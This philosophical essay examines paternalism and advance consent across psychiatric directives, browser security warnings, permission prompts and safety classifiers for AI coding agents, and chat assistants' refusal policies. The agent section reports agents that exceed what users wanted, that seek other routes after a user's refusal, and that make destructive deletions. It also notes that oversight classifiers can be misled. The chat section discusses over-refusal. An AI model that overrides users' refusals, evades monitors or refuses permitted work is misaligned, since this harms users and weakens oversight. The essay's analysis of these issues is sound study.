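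A third of the 565 people had been involuntarily detained at least once, and 85% of that group supported the directives, compared with 80% of the others. If they had concluded from detention that the later self was right to resist treatment, their support should have been lower.

Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel version for carers. The question was whether others should respect a care plan that the patient no longer agrees with, and it did not mention force. It opened with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. One opponent worried about patients who needed a hospital but had written in their plans that they wanted to stay at home, so that person had evidently thought of plans for refusing treatment as well as plans for demanding it. Most respondents were presumably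 fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly collected the views of the earlier selves.

Of the 65 people who rejected the directives, 26 said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and got important things done, but feared that psychiatrists would press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression. In that case the disagreement is between the patient and the doctor, rather than between the patient's earlier and later selves.

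### When the earlier and the later self disagree

The main argument for the earlier self is that she was competent when she decided and is impaired now. If that is true, her refusal doesn't express a competent decision, and soft paternalism would allow others to step in even without a directive. The directive is still useful because it records how she wants them to do it, including which hospital and drugs to use and who should look after her children. A doctor who follows it acts on her judgement instead of his own.

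A directive needs much more authority to override a patient who is still competent when she refuses. Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main worry about self-binding directives, which are meant to take effect early in an episode, before the damage is done. That is also when it is hardest to tell whether she has lost capacity. Some scholars would enforce a directive whether or not she has, and others would decide by the level of risk. Most survey respondents seemed to assume that nobody would enforce their directive until their capacity was clearly impaired, and they were confident that the change would be obvious. It may be obvious to them afterwards, but a doctor has to recognise it at the time. If he requires more competence when the danger is greater, he will conclude sooner that a patient has lost capacity when her refusal alarms him.

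A competent person's earlier decision can defeat her later one when she has signed a contract, because the other party relies on it and can hold her to it. But if she makes a promise purely for her own benefit, only she has a claim to its being kept, so it seems that she can release herself from it. Sparrow thinks that people have a right to bind themselves within limits, but calls self-binding, at worst, the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one. Mill set one such limit when he refused to let people sell themselves into slavery, on the ground that freedom does not include giving up freedom altogether. Giving up online poker for a week is nowhere near that limit, but a lifelong directive covering every medical decision would be much closer.

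The later self also knows what has happened since the agreement. Suppose the ship catches fire as the crew row past the Sirens, and Ulysses smells the smoke. He struggles against the ropes, just as he would if he only wanted to reach the singers. The men have wax in their ears and orders to ignore him, so they tie him tighter. A patient's directive can fail in the same way. It may name a drug that her doctors have since found to be damaging her kidneys, and her objection to the drug will look like the resistance she told them to expect.

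This suggests that advance consent should cover only objections the person foresaw. If a patient has asked her doctors in advance to ignore her when she says that she is cured and that her sister is poisoning her, they can ignore those claims. But if she says that the drug is hurting her kidneys, they should order a blood test, because she never agreed to have that objection ignored.

### Expiry dates, waiting periods and third parties

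Of the 37 ambivalent respondents in the survey, 36 raised practical problems with writing a directive or putting it into effect. A common worry was that a person might change her mind without updating it. An expiry date deals with that by making her decide again, but the directive should not expire during a crisis, when she needs it most. One solution is for her to renew it every year while she is well, and for a directive already in use to continue until the episode ends.

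A cooling-off period helps to separate a passing urge from a real change of mind. Suppose 100 gamblers ask for an early end to their bans, 20 because they have changed their minds for good and 80 because they have an urge to bet. If half of the remaining urges fade every six hours, only five of the 80 will still want release after 24 hours, along with the other 20. The wait raises the share who have really changed their minds from 20% to 80%, and no one has to judge any gambler's state of mind.

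A one-day waiting period would not work for mania, which can last for weeks. If half of those still manic recovered every three weeks, about 77 of the 80 would still be asking for release after a day. The wait has to outlast the episode, but making someone wait two months to refuse a drug would be cruel if she had a good reason to refuse it.

Somebody else then has to judge the reason. Ulysses's crew are reliable because they can't hear the Sirens, but that also means they can't hear him say that the ship is on fire. The third party should be immune to the temptation but able to listen. The person should also choose the third party herself, while she is well, and be free to replace them. One respondent described a controlling family, and another asked how anyone would know whether a patient had been befriended for her money. A relative who stands to inherit is a bad choice to guard her bank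 account, and so is a company that earns a fee whenever she spends.

### An AI system installed in a calm hour

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply these questions to AI systems. They adapt an example from Goldman about two friends on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train, but is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the downtown one, and the other drags him off. London and Heidari regard such paternalism as justified if four conditions hold:

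1. The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed and thought about it.
2. The man is ignorant of a fact that would lead him to make that choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The burden on him does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

Pulling him off by the hand meets the fourth condition, but injuring him to keep him off the train would not. The first three conditions are close to Mill's reasons for seizing the walker at the bridge. London and Heidari think cases that meet all four are probably rare.

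London and Heidari imagine someone who knows she is vulnerable to scams. In a "cool hour" she installs an AI system that disconnects scam calls, deletes scam texts, and stops her from buying gift cards after she receives such a message. Fraudsters like gift cards because a victim can read out the code over the phone. London and Heidari also mention software that makes people solve simple maths problems before sending messages, so that they can't write to anyone while drunk. They say such systems are permissible because the person starts them herself, aims them at specific behaviour she can foresee, and limits how long they last and how much they restrict.

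London and Heidari present these as cases of justified paternalism, but they fit the four conditions poorly. The drunk man who wants to write to his former girlfriend may know every relevant fact. The woman on the phone may not know that the caller is a fraudster, but the system could tell her, so the third condition fails. The system is permissible mainly because she installed it. If her son had secretly installed the same software on her phone, it would restrict her in the same way, and she would be right to complain. London and Heidari themselves say that buying a monitoring system for a relative who values privacy over safety is unjustified paternalism.

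They also give a formal test of whether an interaction respects a person's plans. Let *Q* be the set of lives open to her before the system intervenes, *Q′* the set open to her afterwards, and *v* her considered values. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of her best options, those that no other option beats by her own values. The intervention is permissible only if:

for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), there is some *b′* in *Q′* such that *v*(*b′*) is at least as good as *v*(*b*)

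In words, the system may take options away as long as it leaves her something at least as good as each of her best ones. Blocking gift cards for an hour after a suspicious call easily meets this condition. Blocking them permanently might not, if she sends one to each grandchild every Christmas and no other present would please them as much.

The test treats *v* as fixed, as London and Heidari acknowledge. It can therefore protect a woman's considered values from a passing impulse, but it doesn't cover cases where those values have changed. If she now cares more about managing her own money than about avoiding fraud, a system that still applies last year's *v* will frustrate the plans it was supposed to serve. The simplest remedy is to let her remove the system after a wait of a few days. She must not have to prove that her new values are wise, but the wait is needed so that a fraudster can't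 talk her through the removal during a phone call.

### Whether clicking "I agree" is advance consent

A company could try to get advance consent from all its customers by adding a clause to its terms of service. Suppose clause 47 of a payment app's terms allows the company to block any payment it believes would harm the customer. Two years after clicking "I agree", a woman tries to lend her brother £2,000, and the app blocks the loan because he has a history of bad debts. She agreed to the clause, but she never considered whether the company should decide if her brother deserves a loan.

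Ulysses's consent was better than the woman's in almost every respect. He knew which song he would hear, he chose the ropes, and he could have refused them and still sailed. The woman agreed to something so vague that it could cover a fraudster, a brother or a bottle of wine. She may also have had little choice. London and Heidari warn that as people come to depend on some online services, the firms that control those services can extract concessions by threatening to lock people out.

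Clicking could still count as advance consent if the company asked properly. The question should have its own screen and name the act, for example "Block gift-card purchases for one hour after a suspicious call". It should also say who can lift the block and when it will end. The customer must be able to say no and keep her account. A yearly reminder would help, because few people remember what they clicked years ago. This takes perhaps a minute, much less than a psychiatric patient spends with her doctors on a directive, but the stakes are usually smaller.

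Even if a clause in the terms isn't consent to a veto, it can give notice that the company won't process payments to accounts the police have flagged, which protects other people, or won't lend money on certain conditions, which protects the company. But the clause can't turn the company's opinion of her brother into her own decision.

### When the veto protects other people

Advance consent matters much less when a veto protects others. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined an extreme example, a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. If a man is about to decide to kill his neighbour, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft, because Savulescu and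 Persson accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

Nobody asks the would-be murderer to agree, and the argument from consent doesn't require it, because his neighbour's life is not his to risk. Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend the machine on this ground in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies taking away more freedom than the law does, by making murder impossible as well as illegal.

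The philosopher John Harris finds the machine horrific. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had already argued that goodness requires the freedom to fall, which Milton's God gave to humanity, because there is no virtue in doing what you must. Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on the work of Harry Frankfurt. A man has a mechanism in his brain that would force him to decide rightly if he were about to decide wrongly, but he decides rightly by himself, so the mechanism never operates. He has the same reasons as anyone else and seems to deserve the same praise. This is a good reply for the great majority, who never come close to murder. The machine also saves the neighbour of a would-be murderer by changing the murderer's mind, though he gets no credit for sparing him.

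Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, has a stronger objection, which does not depend on virtue. If someone secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never try to travel and never find out. Harris also describes seriously ill people who hoard painkillers in case they need to end their lives, and imagines the machine swapping the pills for sugar. These examples show that a hidden veto can wrong a person who never runs into it. But a person may have a right to choose to travel or to die, whereas nobody has a right to commit murder. Swapping the pills is disturbing because the machine is now protecting people from themselves instead of protecting victims, and it would need their consent to do that.

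Sparrow objects to the machine's power over everyone, including people it never stops. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, he compares them to slaves whose kind master lets them do as they please. Such slaves are still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But if its members were about to permit the torture of innocent people, the machine would change their minds too, so the assembly would not fully control the machine.

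A review would also have trouble finding false alarms. An innocent man tackled by a police officer knows it happened and can complain. But if the God Machine misreads a surgeon's decision to operate as a decision to kill, she changes her mind about operating, and neither she nor her patient learns that anything stopped her. She had no right to refuse a veto that protects her patient, but she needs to know that it was used so that she can challenge the mistake.

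## Confirmation prompts: web browsers and AI agents

A confirmation prompt asks for a decision just before the act, and may do so dozens of times a day, whereas advance consent lets a person decide once, at leisure. Browser security warnings are the best-measured prompts of this kind, because browser makers can count how often people go ahead.

A browser warns users when a site is on a list of pages that spread malicious software (malware) or imitate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). It also warns them when it cannot verify a site's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity on an encrypted connection. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what users of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox did after 25,405,944 such warnings in May and June 2013.

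| Warning | Went ahead in Firefox | Went ahead in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These figures are out of date, since both browsers have changed their warnings. But the figures contradicted a common belief among security experts that users ignore all warnings. That belief came from laboratory studies, mostly of older warnings. In one study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

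People were also right to treat the warnings differently. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but users often had good reason to dismiss a certificate warning. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off a false certificate warning because they were misconfigured.

The large gap between Chrome and Firefox on certificate errors is harder to explain. Firefox required three clicks to go ahead and Chrome only one, but the extra clicks probably weren't the cause, since 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they must. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning that a user had already clicked through. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of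 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox. Many of the warnings that Chrome users couldn't bypass were on sites such as PayPal, where people might have been more careful, given the choice.

Google then tested a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome, which cut the click-through rate from about 68% to 56%. A later redesign, which made the safe choice a bright button and put the risky one behind a link, raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. Yet Google's researchers concluded that they had failed to make the warning well understood. The redesign probably prevented a lot of harm, but it did so mostly by steering people who still didn't know what the danger was.

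### Certificate errors with no way past

Suppose a woman checks her bank account on a café's Wi-Fi, and an attacker on the same network impersonates the bank. Her browser detects that the certificate is wrong and warns her. If she clicks past the warning, the attacker may obtain the cookies, small files that keep her logged in, and can then pose as her.

The bank can rule this out by using a technical standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, also known as RFC 6797 (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012). During a secure visit, the site sends the browser an instruction that lasts for a set time, for example 90 days. Until it expires, the browser turns every insecure link to that site into a secure one, and ends the connection if it finds any error in the certificate. The user gets no button for going ahead, which is described in the standard as "no user recourse".

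The standard gives two reasons. The first is that people click through warnings and compromise their own security. A 2009 draft, *Strict Transport Security*, described the aim as preventing users from "unintentionally downgrading their security". This is a soft paternalist reason because it concerns people who don't mean to take the risk. The second is that a site opts in to the strict treatment by sending the instruction.

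The bank agreed to remove the option of going ahead, but nobody asked the woman in the café whether she wanted to lose it. The best defence of the block is that the bank is refusing to deal with her over a connection that a stranger may control, as it could refuse to discuss her account on a crossed telephone line. She has no right to the bank's service on terms the bank rejects, and the bank may have to refund whatever the attacker steals.

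This defence is much weaker for a site that publishes recipes. A reader who doesn't log in has little to lose, but she can't read the page if the owner renews the certificate a day late. The strict standard blocks the page whether or not the browser is certain of an attack. Otherwise, according to Akhawe and Felt, browsers block when they are certain and warn when they might be wrong.

The site's promise makes a certificate error a more reliable sign of an attack, because a site that has promised good certificates should seldom have a bad one by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that one certificate error in 1,000 on ordinary sites comes from an attack, and that sites making the promise have 99% fewer innocent errors. About one error in 11 on those sites would then come from an attack. Most blocks would still be false alarms, so the veto is worthwhile only where an attack would do more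 than ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, as it easily would if it exposed a bank account but not if it altered a recipe.

Hodges and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. If a company issues its own certificates, users can't reach its sites unless the company first installs those certificates in their browsers. A site that extends the instruction to all its subdomains can make any without a secure connection unreachable. The browser's record of sites that require secure connections can also reveal which sites someone has visited, so it could be used to track them.

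The standard also suggests that browsers let users mark sites as strict themselves. A user who did this for her bank would be consenting to the block in advance. Browsers may also let users delete a site's instruction, but the standard says this should be a deliberate and well-considered act, not another prompt to click through.

### When a click is not a decision

People pay less attention to a warning that appears often, an effect called **habituation**. Akhawe and Felt found signs of it in Chrome. People clicked through the warning for the most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the warning for expired certificates, a rarer error, 57.4% of the time and took longer to do so. People clicked the link that explained the error in only 1.6% of cases.

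This evidence doesn't prove habituation, because a common error may also be a harmless one that people have learned to recognise. Firefox offered to remember each exception permanently, and users unticked the box 21.3% of the time, so some were clearly thinking. But 1.7 seconds is hardly long enough to read a paragraph about certificates.

Habituation is a problem for the argument from consent. When a person clicks through a warning by reflex, premise 3 still holds, because she could have turned back, but premise 4 fails, because she has not made an informed decision. She is like Mill's walker with his letter, except that she doesn't look at the warning because she has seen so many before.

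A user who clicks through warnings out of habit needs a warning that differs from the last fifty, or fewer warnings before it. Her habit doesn't entitle the software to block her. A designer who wears out a user's attention with pointless prompts can't then cite her inattention as a reason to overrule her, nor can he fairly treat her click as proof that she accepted the risk. Other people may still count the click as consent, since they tend to accept consent as valid when someone was able to think about it and didn't. But that is a better reason for holding her to her choice when she saw one prompt than when she saw two hundred.

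### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, such as editing files or sending requests to other systems. Its prompts look like browser warnings, but they ask for the user's permission. A user needs nobody's permission to visit a site her browser has warned her about, because the visit is her own act, but an agent needs her permission to delete a file because it would be acting on her property. Billings described this arrangement for aircraft as management by consent.

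A careless click matters more with an AI agent than with a web browser. A user who clicks past a browser warning without reading it still does what she set out to do, but if she approves an agent's command without reading it, the agent does something she never chose.

Current products require the user's approval for some acts but not others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programming agent originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, the user can approve that act once or all acts of that type for the session (OpenAI, 2026). A company's administrators can also impose rules that its employees cannot override.

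Many prompts give the user very little information. A survey of agents, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow "this action", without describing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and judged that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not explained what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. As with Davidov's temporary files, the user agrees to an act as described and gets a different one.

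### How often people say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands through without a prompt.

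Most commands are safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't show that users were careless, just as high override rates don't show that clinicians are. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. They were evidently willing to disagree when asked once, in plain words. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, though, because people can object to a plan for many more reasons than they can to a command that lists a folder's contents.

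*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that asks less often when people approve quickly could therefore remove the last safeguard for users who have stopped checking what they approve.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people approve commands they should refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

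An approval is weak evidence that a command is safe when people also approve most dangerous commands. If one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, then by Bayes' rule an approval lowers the chance that the command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%. Late in a long session, when people approve 95% of dangerous commands, the chance falls only to 0.98%. A prompt at that stage requires an extra click and provides almost no protection.

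These numbers combine ordinary users with paid testers, who had little to lose because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. The browser studies suggest that people click through warnings more often in a laboratory, so developers working on their own code may well do better than 13.6%. But the decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

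### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by having a second AI model decide most of the approvals. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, the agent can read files and edit within the project without any check. For most other acts, a classifier (a model that sorts acts into allowed and blocked) reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence it. It looks for acts such as deleting data irreversibly, sending secrets outside or switching off security controls. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed.

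*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would all have interrupted a user under the old arrangement. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

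The classifiers' results vary by test. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In its earlier trial on 52 real incidents where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report that their model caught 90.3% of artificial cases of the same kind, but say it can be misled and offers no guarantees.

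Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful acts that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mode. All these figures come from companies that gain when agents work longer without stopping, but they are the best evidence available and are consistent with the browser data.

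False alarms are less of a problem here than in cars or hospitals. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary acts. At that rate, if one act in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those, only about one block in six is correct. That would be intolerable in a car, where a wrong block can leave the driver stranded, but a wrongly blocked agent usually just tries another method. The user can also leave auto mode or run the command herself, so the block restricts the agent much more than it restricts her. The argument from consent applies to her own decisions, not to acts the agent thought of on its own.

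The classifier has to judge whether the user agreed to the act. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* defines consent narrowly, using the example of an imaginary employee, Emily, who asks for permission to view a dashboard. Her "yes" covers one request for viewing access, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access would need a fresh confirmation. The article adds that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the button itself.

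Refusals have a scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies them permission. This is helpful if the user objected to the route, but if she objected to the result, the agent is overruling her. In that case, her refusal of one command should cover every other way of getting that result.

A developer who turns on auto mode has decided to let a classifier approve commands for her. But in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, with a notice to users who had not set their own default. Those users had been able to veto every command, and they lost that power unless they acted to keep it. The change probably makes them safer, because they seldom used the veto and used it badly when they did, but notifying them was not the same as getting their consent. Anthropic could have obtained it by asking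 one question on its own screen, with both modes described fairly.

Some users prefer to write their own standing rules. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), earlier research by Michael and Roesner found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule allowing an agent to edit a folder may be sensible when written but dangerous after someone moves the payroll there. Like a psychiatric directive, such a rule should cover only what its author foresaw.

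### Deleting a database under three designs

Suppose a developer has two databases, one with customers' orders and one left over from testing. She tells an agent to tidy up the project and delete the old test database. The agent confuses the two and is about to delete the orders.

If the software asks for approval every time, the deletion might be the 58th of 60 prompts, after 57 harmless ones that she has approved. It appears as one line of code containing the database's name. If she is like Anthropic's testers, she has about a 5% chance of catching the mistake.

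If the software asks for confirmation only before irreversible acts, the agent can inspect the system without interrupting the user, and she gets a single, more informative prompt. For example, it could include the facts that the database has two million rows, last changed four minutes ago and has no backup. She has already asked for the deletion, so "are you sure?" would only repeat the question. The time of the last change is the most useful detail because it suggests that the database is still in use and is not an abandoned test database.

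This design depends on sorting actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting them by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, mostly sorts them by location. Its agents may edit files in the user's own project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a job. A program can check location more easily than harm, but location is only a rough guide to harm, since a project folder can hold the only copy of a file.

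If the software blocks the deletion, the developer has to do it herself. This is a refusal, like a chat assistant declining to answer. It becomes a veto if her employer's rules also stop her from deleting the orders. She then has little ground for complaint, because the orders belong to her employer and matter to its customers.

A rough calculation helps to choose between the designs. Its assumptions are that one such task in 100 is aimed at the wrong database, that a routine prompt takes five seconds and an informative one takes twenty, and that deleting a database by hand takes ten minutes. In the last column, only the 5% share comes from an experiment.

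| Design | User's time per 100 tasks | Share of wrong deletions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 500 minutes | 5% |
| Ask only for irreversible acts | 33 minutes | 50% |
| Block | 1,000 minutes | 80% |

On these assumptions, asking every time is worse than asking once, however bad the loss would be. Blocking is better than asking once only if a wrong deletion would be worse than losing about 54 hours of work. Losing the customers' orders could easily be that bad, but losing the test data wouldn't be. So the agent should be blocked from deleting the orders and should have to ask once before deleting the test database. But the agent has confused the two, so the block has to depend on a label that a person has put on the database, not on the agent's description of it.

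Making the deletion reversible would help more than any of these. If the system kept deleted databases for 30 days and recovering one took an hour, letting the agent delete without asking would lose the user 60 minutes per 100 tasks. Asking once would lose 63, counting both the prompts and the mistakes that got past them. The prompt would then take more time than it saved, provided somebody noticed the loss within the 30 days. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions, but found that only 20% of developers logged or audited those actions. The other 80% might not learn that the orders were gone until a customer complained.

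### Help that nobody asked for

Unlike the developer's agent, which had been given a task, household assistants may soon act without any instruction, for example by reordering groceries or rearranging a calendar. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), a field study presented at the International Conference on Information Systems, examined how 305 participants reacted to assistants with different degrees of initiative across 23 everyday scenarios.

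Participants in Mihale-Wilson's study broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism, which seems to mean support that stops short of acting alone, such as advice, rather than Feinberg's view about voluntary choice. Participants consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. This fits the consent-based distinction quite well, since people accepted advice they hadn't requested but objected to unrequested action.

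Participants' reasons fit it less well. They resisted the fully autonomous acts even when they did not feel that these reduced their autonomy. They may have feared mistakes, or disliked an assistant knowing enough about them to act. If so, a more accurate or more discreet assistant might overcome their resistance without asking for their agreement. They may also have lost control without recognising it. An assistant that moves a dentist's appointment to a better time has still made the decision, even if its owner is pleased when she finds out.

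Many Claude Code users let an agent act without asking, but this does not necessarily contradict the participants, because those users had chosen the task and most were presumably watching for a result they wanted. Someone whose assistant cancels a dinner unprompted has made no such choice, and may not know there was a decision to make until her friends ask where she is.

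## Chat assistants: warning, helping or declining

A chat assistant mostly answers questions, so its makers must decide how much it should help. Suppose a 40-year-old woman asks one how to fast for ten days. A fast that long can be dangerous, partly because levels of salts in the blood can fall sharply when a person starts eating again. Some illnesses and medicines make it much riskier. But fasting is legal, people do it for religious and other reasons, and the risk is almost entirely her own. The assistant could reply in roughly four ways.

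| Reply | What she gets | What she doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Plain help | A plan for the ten days | Any mention of the danger |
| Help with a warning | The plan, and an explanation of who should not try it and when to stop | – |
| Partial help | The explanation, and advice to fast only under a doctor's care | The plan |
| Refusal | A statement that the assistant won't help | The plan, and often the explanation too |

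None of these replies stops her from fasting. Help with a warning is closest to what Mill wanted from the officer at the bridge, since she learns of the danger and still decides for herself. Plain help may leave her uninformed. Partial help and refusal both withhold something, but the argument from consent shows only that others may not take her decision away, not that they must help her carry it out. That argument alone is therefore not enough to decide between the four replies.

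### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody who uses a model can override a "root" rule. A user can switch off a user-level rule by saying so, and even hints in the conversation can override a guideline. OpenAI makes as many rules as it can guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

An adult who asks a chat assistant for something risky starts with the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and to refuse only when the rules require it. For example, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a preamble about ethics. On medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give information with a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to a licensed professional.

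Models must not encourage or enable self-harm, and because this is a root rule, no user can consent to an exception. The rule also covers indirect signs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The model should express concern and mention a crisis line, and should not name a shop. He may only want to tie a mattress to the roof of a car, but the mistake would barely inconvenience him, because any hardware shop sells rope. In another example, a user who feels "closer to universal truths" after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI wants the model to suggest rest and a talk with someone she trusts instead of searching for flights, which means judging her competence from a few sentences.

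Under these rules, the woman who wants to fast would probably get partial help or help with a warning. If she added that she hated her body and wanted to hide the fast from her family, she would probably get sympathy and an offer of safer alternatives, because OpenAI handles a very similar request that way in its examples.

OpenAI's examples leave unclear how cautious a model should be about ordinary physical danger. When a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it, the approved reply recommends professional guidance and gives no instructions. When another user asks about his grip on a kitchen knife, OpenAI counts the same recommendation as an unhelpful refusal and wants the model to point out that the grip looks loose. A chainsaw warrants more caution, but a novice who has one within reach may well start it anyway, and he would gain most from being told to use both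 hands.

OpenAI also limits warnings. A model that sees unstable scaffolding above a user should warn the user at once, but if a cook walks away from a lit stove, it should wait until the pan smokes. Like the ground-collision system in fighter jets, the model waits for better evidence so that it interrupts fewer people who are doing nothing wrong.

When other people are at risk, OpenAI is stricter. Its models should withhold detailed instructions for serious harm whatever reason the user gives, and should refuse even harmless information to a user who says he wants it for a crime. For example, a model may tell a curious user the volume of a spherical bomb, but not a user who says he is building one.

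These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for teenagers. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about a model's limits. Neither announcement mentions a change to what adults may ask about risks to themselves.

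OpenAI used to train its models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it introduced "safe completions", which give as much help as the safety rules allow. During training, graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a full plan for the fast scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and an explanation of the risks scores 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.54, so training would favour the explanation.

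If the assistant gives partial help and leaves out the plan without saying so, the woman may think she has read everything worth knowing, a risk that an open refusal avoids. OpenAI already requires its models to tell users when local law has forced them to omit something, and what kind of thing it was. A similar note would suit an answer that omits something for the user's own safety.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on ranked rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might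 plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's autonomy | Help unless a rule requires otherwise | Respect decisions about the user's own life |
| Risk to the user alone | Inform, with a disclaimer; never enable self-harm | Weigh welfare against autonomy, leaning towards autonomy if the activity is legal |
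| Risk to others | Withhold detailed instructions; refuse once the user states a criminal aim | Weigh the likely harm and whether those at risk have consented; a few absolute bans |
| Signs of vulnerability | Offer support and crisis resources | Give welfare more weight; point to emergency help when a life is at risk |

Anthropic comes closer to the consent-based distinction, because it makes the consent of the people at risk one of the things Claude should consider. Its approach is also harder for a user to predict or challenge, since Claude may weigh the same considerations differently in two conversations. Written rules have that problem too if models don't follow them. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced tests of how well they do.

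### Whether a refusal is a veto

If a woman asks an assistant to plan a fast and it declines, she still has every option she had before. She can read a book, ask a doctor or fast without a plan. The assistant's maker is also entitled to refuse to take part. Similarly, a mountain guide may decline to lead a client up a route he thinks is too dangerous, but he may not block the client's way.

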